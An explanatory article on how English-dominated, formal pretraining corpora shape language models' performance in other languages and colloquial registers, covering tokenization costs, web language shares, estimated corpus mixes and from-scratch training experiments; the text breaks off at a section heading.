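# English-centric pretraining corpora and how language models perform in other languages and registers

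## How training text gives a model its languages and registers

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate text by predicting what comes next. Developers train them on very large collections of text, most of it in English. The text they gather in other languages is often news, encyclopedias and official prose, with little ordinary conversation. A model's abilities come largely from its training text, so both imbalances could affect how well it works for people who speak another language or who write to it the way they talk.

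### From raw text to a chatbot

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that does come next slightly more probable. The algorithm repeats this step over billions or trillions of tokens. The model learns French without a separate grammar or dictionary, and only to the extent that French patterns help it predict text in the collection, whether that text is French or resembles French.

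This first and largest stage is called pretraining, and the text it uses is the pretraining corpus. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions.

Developers can then continue next-token training on new text, for example in one language, which is called continued pretraining. This is attractive for a low-resource language, which has little digital text available for training regardless of how many people speak it, because developers don't have to train a new model from scratch. The main risk is forgetting, in which the model can lose earlier abilities as it trains on the new text. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott expects success to depend on the quality of the new corpus and on how its language relates to that of the original corpus, as he writes in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*

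Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In instruction training, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people or another model compare answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The text used at this stage also has a language and a style. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting a base model for dialogue, and the linguists Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* that the resulting dialogue is much less diverse and more artificial than everyday English conversation. A model can therefore produce fluent dialogue even if its training included little real conversation.

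### How a tokenizer divides text

Before a model trains on text, a separate program called the tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. It starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a corpus. It merges that pair into a new symbol and searches again. In English text, "t" and "h" often occur together, so "th" becomes a unit early on, and "the" soon after. Developers stop when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, usually between 50,000 and 260,000 tokens. The vocabulary then normally stays fixed while the model trains.

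Tokenizers keep frequent words whole and split rare ones, even within English. Berglund (2023) gives an example in *Formalizing BPE Tokenization* from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps every word of "taking a ride on a boat" whole, but it splits "aboard" into "ab" and "oard", and "vessel" into "ves" and "sel".

A tokenizer built from mostly English text splits other languages into more tokens. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How LLMs read* (2026) tests one sentence with several tokenizers. "I would like to buy a train ticket to Tokyo, please" takes 13 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer, about one for each word and punctuation mark. The French version, "Je voudrais acheter un billet de train pour Tokyo, s'il vous plaît", takes 19. "Voudrais" (would like) breaks into roughly "v", "oud" and "rais", and "billet" (ticket) into "bil" and "let". The Arabic version takes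 34.

Script can make the problem worse. In UTF-8, the standard text encoding, a basic Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic or Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. When a sequence is too rare to have its own token, the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces, in the worst case single bytes. The Mandarin version of the train-ticket sentence still takes only 15 tokens, probably because the tokenizer's corpus included a lot of Chinese and because each character carries a good deal of meaning. Newer tokenizers with larger vocabularies have narrowed the gaps. With the one OpenAI uses for GPT-5, the French version falls to 15 tokens and the Arabic to 19, while the English stays at 13.

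An experiment in *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) is evidence that the mix of languages in a tokenizer's training text causes it to split some languages into more tokens than others. Serval fitted a series of tokenizers to European Parliament proceedings, changing the proportion of French to English but keeping the algorithm, vocabulary size (50,000) and amount of text the same. With no French in the training text, French needed 81 to 83% more tokens than English for the same sentences. With a quarter of the text in French, it needed 17% more. Raising the share from a quarter to three quarters reduced French tokens by only another 2.3% and increased English tokens by 3.8%. So a modest amount of a language gives most of the benefit, at least for French, which shares an alphabet and many word pieces with English. Serval, whose company lab has built its own French tokenizer, cautions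 that the test cannot explain the gaps in commercial tokenizers, which have to cover many languages and computer code, and whose training data are secret.

Part of the difference in token counts comes from the languages themselves, not the corpus. French translations of English news are about 18% longer in characters, so they would take more tokens under any tokenizer that treated the two languages alike. Word structure also matters. An Arabic word can combine a conjunction, a verb and its object in one written unit, which gives the language a very large number of distinct word forms. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes a tokenizer trained on balanced amounts of five languages that still used 1.97 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 1.53 per English word. Tokenizers trained on each language separately needed about one token per word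 in all five, including Arabic. Arabic's disadvantage therefore seems to arise when its many word forms have to share a limited vocabulary with other languages, even if the training text is balanced.

The evidence is mixed on whether splitting words into more tokens makes a model worse at a language. Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* that current tokenizers serve low-resource languages badly, but they also note that simple measures such as tokens per word correlate only weakly with performance. Serval cites work on 16 African languages by Lundin and colleagues, who found that more tokens per word went with lower accuracy.

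Splitting also affects the English share, the proportion of a corpus that is English. Suppose a corpus holds 90 English documents and 10 Hindi ones, all with the same amount of content. The English share is 90% in documents. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) reports that Hindi needs 4.78 times as many tokens as English for the same content on GPT-4's tokenizer, so the English share in tokens is only about 65%. On the tokenizer of the later GPT-4o, where the ratio is 1.57, it is about 85%. The text is the same in every case, so a figure for the English share means little without its unit.

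### Loss and perplexity

Validation loss is the standard measure of how well a model predicts text. It is the average prediction error on text that developers held out from training. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and smaller probabilities give larger losses.

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 to three tokens, its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here *e* to the power 1.39, or 4. On average, the model did about as well as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

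Both measures are averages per token, so comparisons between languages need care. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/16 as a single token. Its perplexity on that word is 16. If a second model's tokenizer splits the word in two, and that model gives each piece a probability of 1/4, the word still has a probability of 1/16, but the perplexity is 4. A language whose words split into many tokens can have a lower perplexity for this reason alone, so perplexity is safest for comparing models that share a tokenizer, on the same text.

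Even then, lower perplexity need not mean better performance on a task. Much of the average loss comes from tokens that have little to do with getting an answer right, such as function words and word endings. If one token of a 100-token arithmetic problem is the answer, raising a model's probability for the right answer from 0.4 to 0.6 may take it from usually wrong to usually right, but it lowers the average loss by only 0.004. A model can also get much better at predicting the typical phrasing of Finnish news without getting better at arithmetic. Trott similarly sums up research on model size as showing that larger models with more data generally predict the next word better and are often, but not always, better at other tasks.

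Developers usually draw held-out text from the same sources as the training text, so a low loss on held-out newspaper articles doesn't show how well the model handles text messages.

### Language, dialect and register

Linguists use the neutral word "variety" for any type of language, from English as a whole to the speeches of one politician. The word lets them avoid arguments, often political, about whether Scots, for instance, is a language or a dialect of English. Grieve and colleagues define dialects by the region, class or ethnicity of the people who produce them, and registers by the situation. In Kannada, the word for money is "duddu" in Bengaluru and "rokka" in Dharwad, an example of dialect from *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026). A lawyer who drafts a contract in the morning and texts a friend at lunch changes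 register but not dialect.

One argument from linguistic theory is that every corpus is a sample from some variety of a language, whether or not anyone chose that variety deliberately, and that a language model trained on the corpus is a model of that variety. If a developer wants a model of Indonesian but trains it on Indonesian news, the result is a model of Indonesian news. Only experiments can show how much harm this mismatch does in practice.

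Colloquial language is everyday speech and the informal writing that resembles it. For example, someone might type to a friend, "i'm at the library n they've only got this one old book". A newspaper might report the same fact as "The library holds only one outdated volume on the subject, a student said on Monday." The newspaper version replaces "I" and "they" with "a student" and "the library", and "old book" with "outdated volume". It uses the verbs "holds" and "said" instead of the contracted "'m" and "'ve got". It also drops the spellings "i" and "n" and the word "this", which pointed at something in front of the speaker. Training only on newspapers would therefore give a model examples of most of the ideas in the remark but few of its forms.

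In English the two versions are still plainly one language, but in some communities the distance is much greater. Linguists use the term diglossia for a stable arrangement in which a community uses a formal variety for writing and institutions and another for daily speech. Charles Ferguson brought the term into English in his 1959 article *Diglossia*, with Arabic as one of the main examples. Modern Standard Arabic is the language of newspapers, official documents and schoolbooks across the Arab world, but it is nobody's mother tongue. Children grow up speaking the Arabic of Cairo, Casablanca or Baghdad and learn the standard at school, and speakers from distant regions can struggle to understand one another.

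A version of the library remark shows how far apart the varieties are. "When I went to the library, I only found this old book" is *'indama dhahabtu ila l-maktaba, lam ajid siwa hadha l-kitab al-qadim* in Standard Arabic and *lamma roht el-maktaba, ma-l'et-sh ella l-ketab el-'adim da* in Cairo. The words for "library", "book" and "old" are recognisably the same, but those for "when", "went", "found" and "only" are different. Cairo Arabic negates the verb by putting it between *ma* and *sh*, where Standard Arabic puts *lam* in front, and it places "this" after the noun instead of before it.

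Arabic verbs also mark who is acting. "I went" is *dhahabtu* and "he went" is *dhahaba*, so a corpus of news reports, written mostly in the third person, contains few first-person forms even of the standard language. The dialects have no single settled spelling, and people write them in Arabic script or in Latin letters. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives the example of a Gulf Arabic form spelled "chinna" in the raw text and "kinna" under a common convention. A tokenizer treats the two as different strings.

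Social media has made written dialect easier to find, but Zaghouani warns that such collections often overrepresent young and urban speakers, and topics like politics and entertainment. Formal language also tends to end up in teaching examples and tests. The Arabic sentence about the train ticket is in Modern Standard Arabic, which hardly anyone would use to buy a ticket, according to the University of New Mexico page.

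### Two claims and the evidence that bears on them

Some people claim that a high share of English in the training text weakens a model in other languages. That share can rise in two ways. A developer might add 900 billion tokens of English to a corpus with 10 billion tokens of Finnish. The model then trains on as much Finnish as before, and the added English could either crowd out the Finnish or help it through cross-lingual transfer, the gain or loss in one language caused by training on another. Alternatively, the developer might replace Finnish text with English and keep the corpus the same size. Any damage could then come from having less Finnish. People who worry about the English share do not always make clear which case they mean, though the first calls for less English and the second for more Finnish.

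The other claim is that formal training text leaves models weak on colloquial, first-person language. Madva and colleagues make this claim about the languages of India, many of which are diglossic. They say that models train mostly on the literary style and may do worse when a user writes in a dialect or colloquially. They raise this as a consideration for model builders and do not test it. The effect may be small in some cases, because formal and everyday varieties share much of their grammar and vocabulary, and a model might also apply some of what it learns from English forum posts. A fair test has to vary the register while holding the amount of text constant, and it should check whether the model can both understand and write colloquial language.

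Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Corpus counts show what went into a model but not, by themselves, its effect. Controlled training experiments, which change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, can establish cause, but researchers usually run them on small models and a few languages. Test scores of released models cover the systems people use, but those models differ in size, data and post-training, and many of the tests are translations from English into rather formal prose. Audits of deployed systems come closest to what users get because they include the effects of post-training and safety filters, but for the same reason researchers can rarely use them to trace a failure back to the pretraining corpus.

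## Counts of English and of conversation in pretraining corpora

Most counts of training text start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008. It releases them for free in roughly monthly batches, called crawls, of more than two billion pages each. Few developers train on the raw pages, but most large models have trained on filtered versions. Common Crawl cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 models published between 2019 and 2023 used such versions. The crawl's mix of languages is therefore the usual baseline for judging how English a pretraining corpus is.

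### English on the web

English accounted for 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl, according to Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi (2026), who compared Persian with other languages in *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP*. The share has gradually fallen. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports 41.1% for March 2026, and *Chitrakshara* (2026), a dataset for Indian languages built from crawls from 2013 to 2023, reports about 46%.

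The percentage is a share of pages, with each page counted under one language. Common Crawl runs a program called Compact Language Detector 2 (CLD2) over each HTML page. CLD2 recognises 160 languages and returns up to three per page, but the official table counts only the first, according to the notes to the crawl statistics on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models. A short English page therefore counts as much as a long Bengali one.

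Many web pages mix English with other languages. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, a study of machine-written text, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined pages in the August 2026 crawl with at least 500 characters of main text. English was the only language on 35.9% of them, another 25.0% combined English with another language, and 37.3% had no English. About 61% of these pages therefore contained some English, well above the share in the official table, though on some of them the English may be only menu labels and a cookie notice.

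English has a higher share of websites than of pages. W3Techs (2026), which surveys website technology, found English on 49.7% of the sites whose language it could identify in June 2026.

The lowest estimate comes from *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic and cultural diversity on the internet. It puts English at 20.1% of all web pages in April 2026 and Chinese at 19.0%. Part of the gap between this and higher estimates of English comes from how OBDILCI treats multilingual sites. A hotel site offered in English, French and German has an English version, but English makes up only a third of its versions. OBDILCI estimates an average of 1.6 versions per site across the web and 3 among the million most visited sites. English has 21.8% of the pages on those popular sites, which, at three versions per site, would be consistent with about 65% of them having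 an English version.

OBDILCI's two figures for Chinese are much further apart, at 19.0% for the whole web and 2.8% for the popular sites. It attributes such differences to the traffic rankings used to list popular sites, because those rankings favour European languages. The whole-web figures rely on estimates, since nobody can visit every page, and are hard to check. They are close to Common Crawl's figures for Persian (0.86% against 0.70%) but far from them for Hindi (3.77% against about 0.2%). If OBDILCI is even roughly right, Common Crawl misses most of the Hindi web. Common Crawl's figures matter more for training models, since developers can only train on pages that someone has collected.

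### Pages per speaker

Dividing a language's share of web pages by its share of the world's speakers shows whether it is over- or underrepresented on the web. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

About 18.5% of people speak English as a first or later language, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). English's 40.6% share of crawled pages is 2.2 times that figure. Gujarati, a language of western India, has about 65 million speakers, or 0.79% of a world population of 8.2 billion, according to *IndicJR* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages. It made up 0.0127% of the August 2026 crawl, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report on the official table. That is 0.016 times its share of the world population, so English has nearly 140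 times as many pages per speaker as Gujarati.

The table extends the calculation. Most page shares come from *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, but Hindi's comes from *Chitrakshara* and Tagalog's from *M-GATE*. The crawls were made some months apart, which hardly affects ratios that differ this much.

| Language | Share of crawled pages (%) | Share of world's speakers (%) | Ratio |
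|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| English | 40.6 | 18.5 | 2.2 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.39 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Hindi | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.027 |
| Gujarati | 0.0127 | 0.79 | 0.016 |
| Tagalog | 0.010 | 0.98 | 0.010 |

Japanese and German have more pages per speaker than English, partly because so many people speak English as a second language. If only its roughly 390 million native speakers were counted, English's ratio would be above 8. Either way, the widest gap is between the languages of richer countries, including English, and languages such as Hindi and Tagalog, which have hundreds or tens of millions of speakers but almost no pages in the crawl.

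Keenable counts 122 languages with less than 0.1% of pages each and puts their combined native speakers at about 1.7 billion. That total is rough, because the report found sources for the speaker numbers of only seven of the languages. *M-GATE* says that CLD2 probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts, such as Khmer and Assamese. Script cannot explain the position of Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet, and *M-GATE* points instead to the dominance of English on the Philippine web.

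### English in the corpora of released models

Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data. OpenAI reported in 2020 that about 93% of the words in GPT-3's corpus were English. Meta reported about 90% for Llama 2 in 2023. In 2024, it reported that about 8% of the tokens in Llama 3's final mix were multilingual, meaning not English.

Russian, German and French each made up 0.2% of Llama 2's pretraining corpus, and Spanish, Japanese and Chinese 0.1% each. Most of the rest of the non-English portion was text that Meta's software could not assign to any language, much of it computer code.

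Document length, like tokenization, can make a language's share of a corpus depend on the unit counted. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of text from German academic websites, German and English together make up 76% of the web documents but 65% of their tokens. Latin makes up 0.3% of the documents but 4.3% of the tokens, because a few Latin documents are very long.

Recent open projects have moved away from corpora that are about 90% English. Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions released in 2025, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. Roughly 40% of those tokens were not English. Common Corpus, about two trillion tokens of openly licensed and public-domain text, is less than half English. FineWeb2 covers more than 1,000 languages and excludes English so that developers can combine it with an English corpus in any proportion.

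### Estimating a share that developers do not disclose

Most models have no published counts of the languages in their pretraining corpora. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026), of the Japanese company CyberAgent, propose estimating the mix of languages from a model's own output. A base model imitates its pretraining corpus, so the mix of languages it writes in without a prompt should roughly match the mix in the corpus.

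The researchers had each model write 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, prompted only with the marker for the start of a text. They sampled each token at the probability the model assigned to it. A setting that favoured the likeliest tokens, as chatbots often use, would have exaggerated the share of English. They ran fastText, a language-identification program, on every sequence and used the percentage in each language to estimate the makeup of the training corpus. For comparison, they ran the same program on 100,000 documents from Common Crawl.

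| Source of text | English (%) | Largest other language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0 | Russian, 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.3 | Chinese, 2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 77.7 | Chinese, 16.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 73.4 | Chinese, 22.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 74.9 | Spanish, 6.2 |
| Sarashina2.2 | 73.7 | Japanese, 21.3 |
| LLM-jp-3 | 63.4 | Japanese, 36.4 |

Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, Gemma from Google, and the last two from Japanese developers. By these estimates, even the models built for Japanese had more English in their training data than any other language.

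Takase and Honda tested the method on Llama 2, whose real language mix is public. They compared the real and estimated lists using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when both lists put every pair of languages in the same order and 0 when they agree on only half the pairs. The correlation was 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.80 for the 13-billion one, or agreement on roughly nine pairs in ten.

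The result is weaker support than it may look, because rank correlation compares only the order of the languages. If a corpus were 90% English, 6% Chinese and 4% Spanish, an estimate of 50%, 30% and 20% would score a perfect 1. Two further runs on the 13-billion version, with different random seeds, gave coefficients of 0.70 and 0.71, and Takase and Honda do not explain why both are below the 0.80 they report first. Among models whose developers had released the corpus, the coefficient was 0.71 for the American model OLMo and 0.61 and 0.63 for two versions of LLM-jp.

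Meta's figure for Llama 3 is a better check on the level of the estimates. Takase and Honda's estimate for Llama 3.1 leaves 7.7% for languages other than English, close to the 8% of tokens Meta reported. One match cannot validate the method for other model families, but it suggests that the estimates are not wildly off.

Several things could still bias these estimates. A sequence's language depends heavily on its first few tokens, so a small error in their probabilities can shift the whole distribution. Gemma 3's Spanish share is about four times its French or German share, which could come from Google's corpus or from such an error. FastText has to label every input as some human language, and it probably counts a good deal of computer code as English. The researchers also had each model keep generating after it ended a text, so one sequence can contain several texts but gets only one label.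 The estimates are shares of sequences, which may differ from shares of documents or tokens.

Takase and Honda also sampled small members of each family, such as a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3, and larger members may have had a different mix of training data. They used base models because post-training makes the estimate less reliable. On chat versions of Llama 2, the correlation fell to about 0.6.

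### How the English share rises between web and corpus

The crawl sample was 43% English and Llama 2's corpus about 90%. A developer who started from that sample and kept every English document would have to discard about 11 of every 12 documents in other languages to reach 90%. Reaching Apertus's 60% would mean discarding half of them. Real corpora also include books and code, much of it with English comments, but these figures give an idea of how strong the selection for English is. That selection happens in several stages.

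Common Crawl's software starts from a list of seed addresses and follows links outward, giving priority to sites near the centre of the web's link network. Its requests also carry a header asking for English content, according to a Common Crawl note. The crawl may therefore collect only the English version of a site that chooses its language automatically.

Common Crawl has tried to correct the imbalance. In December 2024 it launched the Web Languages Project, in which speakers of other languages submit addresses for its seed list. By September 2025 it had received 266 contributions from 67 people and added more than 4,700 addresses. In 2026 the Qatar Computing Research Institute donated 30,000 domains from the Arabic-speaking world. Common Crawl cut these to 18,200 by removing sites that were low-quality, unreachable or no longer in Arabic, according to Laurie Burchell, an engineer there.

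The institute had originally found these domains in 80 earlier crawls. Burchell found only 46% of the 19,001 that passed the quality checks in the three most recent crawls, so a site can drop out after entering the crawl. The August 2026 crawl covered 33.1 million registered domains (Common Crawl, 2026), so the Arabic seeds alone would be a very small addition. Their effect depends on how many more Arabic pages the crawler reaches through their links.

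Developers then have to sort the pages by language, and the software for this makes more mistakes on web pages than on the clean text researchers usually test it on. *CommonLID* (2026), from Common Crawl, is a test set of web text in 109 languages that volunteers labelled by hand. Common Crawl reports that the best of eight language-identification programs had an F1 score of 60 out of 100 on it. A program's F1 score for a language falls when it labels other text as that language and when it misses text in that language.

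In published examples, one language identification program mislabeled a French review of holiday accommodation as Maltese and an English footnote with a Nigerian author's name as Dagbani, a language of Ghana. It also labeled a French blog that opened "cOuCoU ToUs lE MoNdE" (hi everyone) as containing no language. A pipeline that drops unidentified text would discard that blog, so such errors can make a French corpus both smaller and more formal.

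Language-identification errors that are negligible for English can make up much of the data for a language with few pages. The August crawl held roughly 860 million English pages, if the English share had not changed since July. About 210,000 pages, or 0.010% of the crawl, would be labeled Tagalog. If a program mislabeled one English page in 10,000 as Tagalog, about 86,000 of those pages, some 40%, would be English. A developer could then train on a "Tagalog" corpus that was largely English, or delete the corpus because it looked like rubbish.

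Developers then filter for quality, usually with small classifiers that score each page. The evidence is mixed on whether classifiers built on English text give other languages lower scores. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) compares the scores that five classifiers give to English and non-English websites. The median score from Nemotron Quality was 0.49 for English sites and 0.37 for others, and FineWeb2-HQ also favoured English. FineWeb-Edu scored the two groups almost the same. The classifier from DCLM, an English dataset project, strongly favoured non-English sites, with a median of 0.001 for English and 0.289 for the rest. The paper treats that result as inflation and does not conclude that non-English pages are better.

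A classifier trained mostly on English can thus score text in other languages too high or too low, so its scores are weak evidence of quality there. Language selection has a clearer effect on the English share, because the pipelines for DCLM and the original FineWeb discard pages that do not appear to be English before using any quality score.

Finally, developers decide how much of each language to use. Chinese made up 4.1% of the crawl sample but an estimated 22.8% of what Qwen 3 wrote, and Japanese made up 4.2% of the sample but an estimated 36.4% of what LLM-jp-3 wrote. The share of English is similarly high in other models at least partly because developers chose it. Takase and Honda suggest a reason in their cost analysis: scores on translated tests of skills such as arithmetic improve with the total amount of training, whatever the language, so a developer who aims for high scores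 on those tests gains little by adding other languages.

### How much of the text is conversation

Registers are harder to count than languages, and Common Crawl publishes no table of them. The linguists Douglas Biber, Jesse Egbert and Mark Davies had readers classify about 48,500 English web pages for the Corpus of Online Registers of English, which they described in 2015. Narrative, including news reports and stories, made up nearly a third of the pages. Interactive discussion, such as forums and question-and-answer pages, made up about 6%, and transcripts of speech less than 1%. Close to 30% combined registers, such as news and opinion. Discussion may make up a larger share of the text than of the pages, because a long forum thread can hold far more words than a news report.

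Official prose makes up a much larger share of pretraining data in some smaller languages than in English. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a dataset of 118 million articles from state media, measures the share of FineWeb2 that comes from such outlets, which is 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. In the English FineWeb, the share is between 0.2% and 0.5%, depending on the crawl. State media is only one kind of formal text, so the total share of formal text in these languages is probably higher.

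Larger languages do have informal text. The Persian collection hmBlogs, for example, gathers almost 20 million posts from blogs, which come to over 6.8 billion tokens. Matina, a cleaned collection of Persian web text, is about ten times as large. Mortazavi and colleagues note that private dialogue, regional usage and well-documented colloquial text remain sparse in Persian. The newer HarfoSokhan pairs six million colloquial sentences with formal equivalents, but it was built for converting one style into the other and can't replace text that people wrote to each other.

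Testimole-Conversational gathers more than 30 billion words from Italian discussion boards, posted from 1996 to 2024, and shows how much conversational text a deliberate search can find. People there ask questions, contradict each other and write about themselves, which news reporters rarely do. The posts still differ from speech because their writers had time to think and edit, and could not rely on tone of voice or shared surroundings.

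Face-to-face talk is rarer still. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's site Schneier on Security, argues that language models have almost no access to unscripted conversation, although it is the vast majority of what people say. According to the essay, film and television dialogue is a poor substitute because it is scripted and favours certain situations, with police dramas making up about a quarter of prime-time programmes. The essay compares the result to surviving Latin. Cicero wrote a tenth of it and supplies 70% of its uses of the word "republic", so a reader could easily overestimate how much ordinary Romans talked about the republic.

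The essay gives no count of conversation in any corpus, but a rough calculation supports its view. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos for training. At 150 words a minute, a million hours is about 9 billion words, or some 12 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1% of the roughly 15 trillion tokens Meta used for Llama 3, and many of the videos would be lectures or scripted monologues. A developer could use more recordings, but the essay points out that collecting private conversations on a large scale would seriously invade people's privacy.

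Machine-written text now complicates all these counts. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of the pages in the August 2026 crawl contained text generated or edited by a language model, up from close to zero before 2022, and that the share is higher for English than for other languages. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected. The least connected sites include small businesses, local clubs and personal pages, where a developer might otherwise look for informal human writing.

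## Experiments that vary the share of English in training from scratch

Researchers train several models from scratch on corpora with different mixes of languages and compare them to see how English training data affects performance in other languages. Each run takes a lot of computation, so the models are much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), of the Swiss university EPFL, ran the most direct test of the English share in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on text from mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages. The text covered 30 languages, from Spanish and Chinese to Burmese and Haitian Creole.

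### Displacing other languages and adding English

The researchers varied English's share of the tokens from 0 to 100%. They divided the rest among the other 29 languages so that a language with a thousand times as much text as another got only about eight times as many tokens.

In one series of runs, the corpus always held about 100 billion tokens, so every extra English token replaced a token in another language. The average validation loss on the 29 other languages stayed fairly stable until English reached about 40% of the corpus, then worsened.

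In the other series, the researchers kept the non-English data at about 90 billion tokens and added English. The English data grew from 22 billion tokens to 134 billion, or from 20% to 60% of the corpus. The loss on the non-English languages hardly changed. In both series, the pattern was the same for both model sizes.

The difference arises because, in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, more English leaves less text for the other 29 languages. With no English, they get 3.4 billion tokens each on average. At 40% English they get 2.1 billion each, and at 90% only 0.34 billion, a tenth of the amount with no English. The table also gives the actual figures for Swahili, one of the smaller languages in the experiment.

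| Design | English share of tokens | English tokens (billions) | Average for each other language (billions) | Swahili (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English displaces other text | 0% | 0 | 3.4 | 1.12 |
| English displaces other text | 40% | 40 | 2.1 | 0.67 |
| English displaces other text | 60% | 58 | 1.3 | 0.43 |
| English displaces other text | 90% | 90 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| English added on top | 60% | 134 | 3.1 | 1.00 |

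Of the two corpora that are 60% English, one has more than twice as much Swahili as the other, and the loss follows the amount of Swahili. A claim that a model is bad at Swahili because its corpus was 60% English therefore leaves out the most important number, the amount of Swahili in the corpus.

These percentages also may not carry over to larger models. Foroutan and colleagues saw the first damage at 40% English, but a much larger corpus that is 90% English can contain more non-English text than theirs did. Llama 3 was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, and 8% of that is 1.2 trillion tokens, 12 times as much non-English text as their experiment ever used.

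In a similar example, *ÜberWeb* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, trained models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, of which 7.75% were in 13 languages other than English. That share gave each language about 6 billion tokens, nearly twice the average in Foroutan and colleagues' run with no English. On translated tests, the models did about as well as open models that had used 4 to 10 times as much computation. DatologyAI did not train the same models with a different share of English, so the result can't show whether less English would have been better.

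Whether English displaces another language in a training corpus depends on how much text exists in that language. MADLAD-400, a multilingual web collection, contains 2.8 trillion tokens of English, 705 billion of Russian and 770 million of Swahili. A developer with a budget of one trillion tokens has to choose between Russian and English, because either could fill most of it. All the Swahili would take up less than 0.1% of the budget. Once all of it is included, cutting English would help Swahili only if the developer used the space to repeat the same Swahili pages.

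### English or Russian as the helper language

Foroutan and colleagues also tested whether English is the best language to fill the rest of a corpus. A common view is that a closely related language helps more, so Ukrainian should benefit more from Russian than from English. The team trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on Slavic languages and on languages written in Cyrillic, such as Ukrainian, Czech and Kazakh, and gave a growing share of the 100 billion tokens to English, Russian, or both equally.

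English and Russian helped about equally up to a 50% share. At 60% and above, when the other languages had little text of their own, Russian gave a slightly lower loss. Using both gave the lowest loss. The researchers suggest that English text covers more subjects, while similarity to Russian matters more once a language has very little text.

The comparison does not fully separate the effects of English and Russian as helper languages, because both runs included both languages. According to the token counts in the paper's appendix, Russian counted as one of the other languages in the run with 50% English and still supplied 11% of the tokens. English supplied 15% in the run with 50% Russian.

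The combination's lower loss could also come partly from extra Ukrainian text. When English and Russian together took 50%, Ukrainian received 5.7 billion tokens, compared with 4.7 billion in the English run and 4.2 billion in the Russian one. By the same logic, the experiment slightly understates the value of Russian, which matched English even though the other languages had about 10% less text in the Russian run.

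### The order in which languages enter training

A developer might also try to protect smaller languages by changing the order of the training text. Foroutan and colleagues compared four schedules for the 3-billion-parameter model. The first mixed all languages from the start. The second used only English for the first quarter of training. The third began with English, added Arabic, Chinese and Russian after a quarter of training, and added all other languages at the halfway point. The fourth used those four languages for the first quarter and all languages after that.

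Every schedule ended with about the same loss on the remaining languages. Each addition of new languages caused temporary forgetting, in which the loss on the earlier ones rose and then recovered. Runs that started with English ended up better at it, but they also trained on more English, and the researchers found that this explained the gain.

*Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes Gamayun, a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 12 languages with an emphasis on Russian. Its developers trained it on 2.5 trillion tokens, starting with about 37% English and later raising the share to about 70%. For comparison, they trained another model with more than 70% English throughout. The model with the rising share caught up on English tests and kept its lead on tests in other languages.

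The model with the balanced start had read more text in other languages, which could explain its lead in them without any effect of order. Its catching up in English after reading less English is harder to explain. The developers think that a balanced start aligns the languages inside the model, so that later English text benefits all of them. English may also have been so plentiful in a run of this length that the missing part made little difference. The developers also changed the quality of the text between the two stages, cutting the share from mC4 from 64% to 16%, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the order of languages from that of the order of good and bad text.

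### A formula for the loss in one language

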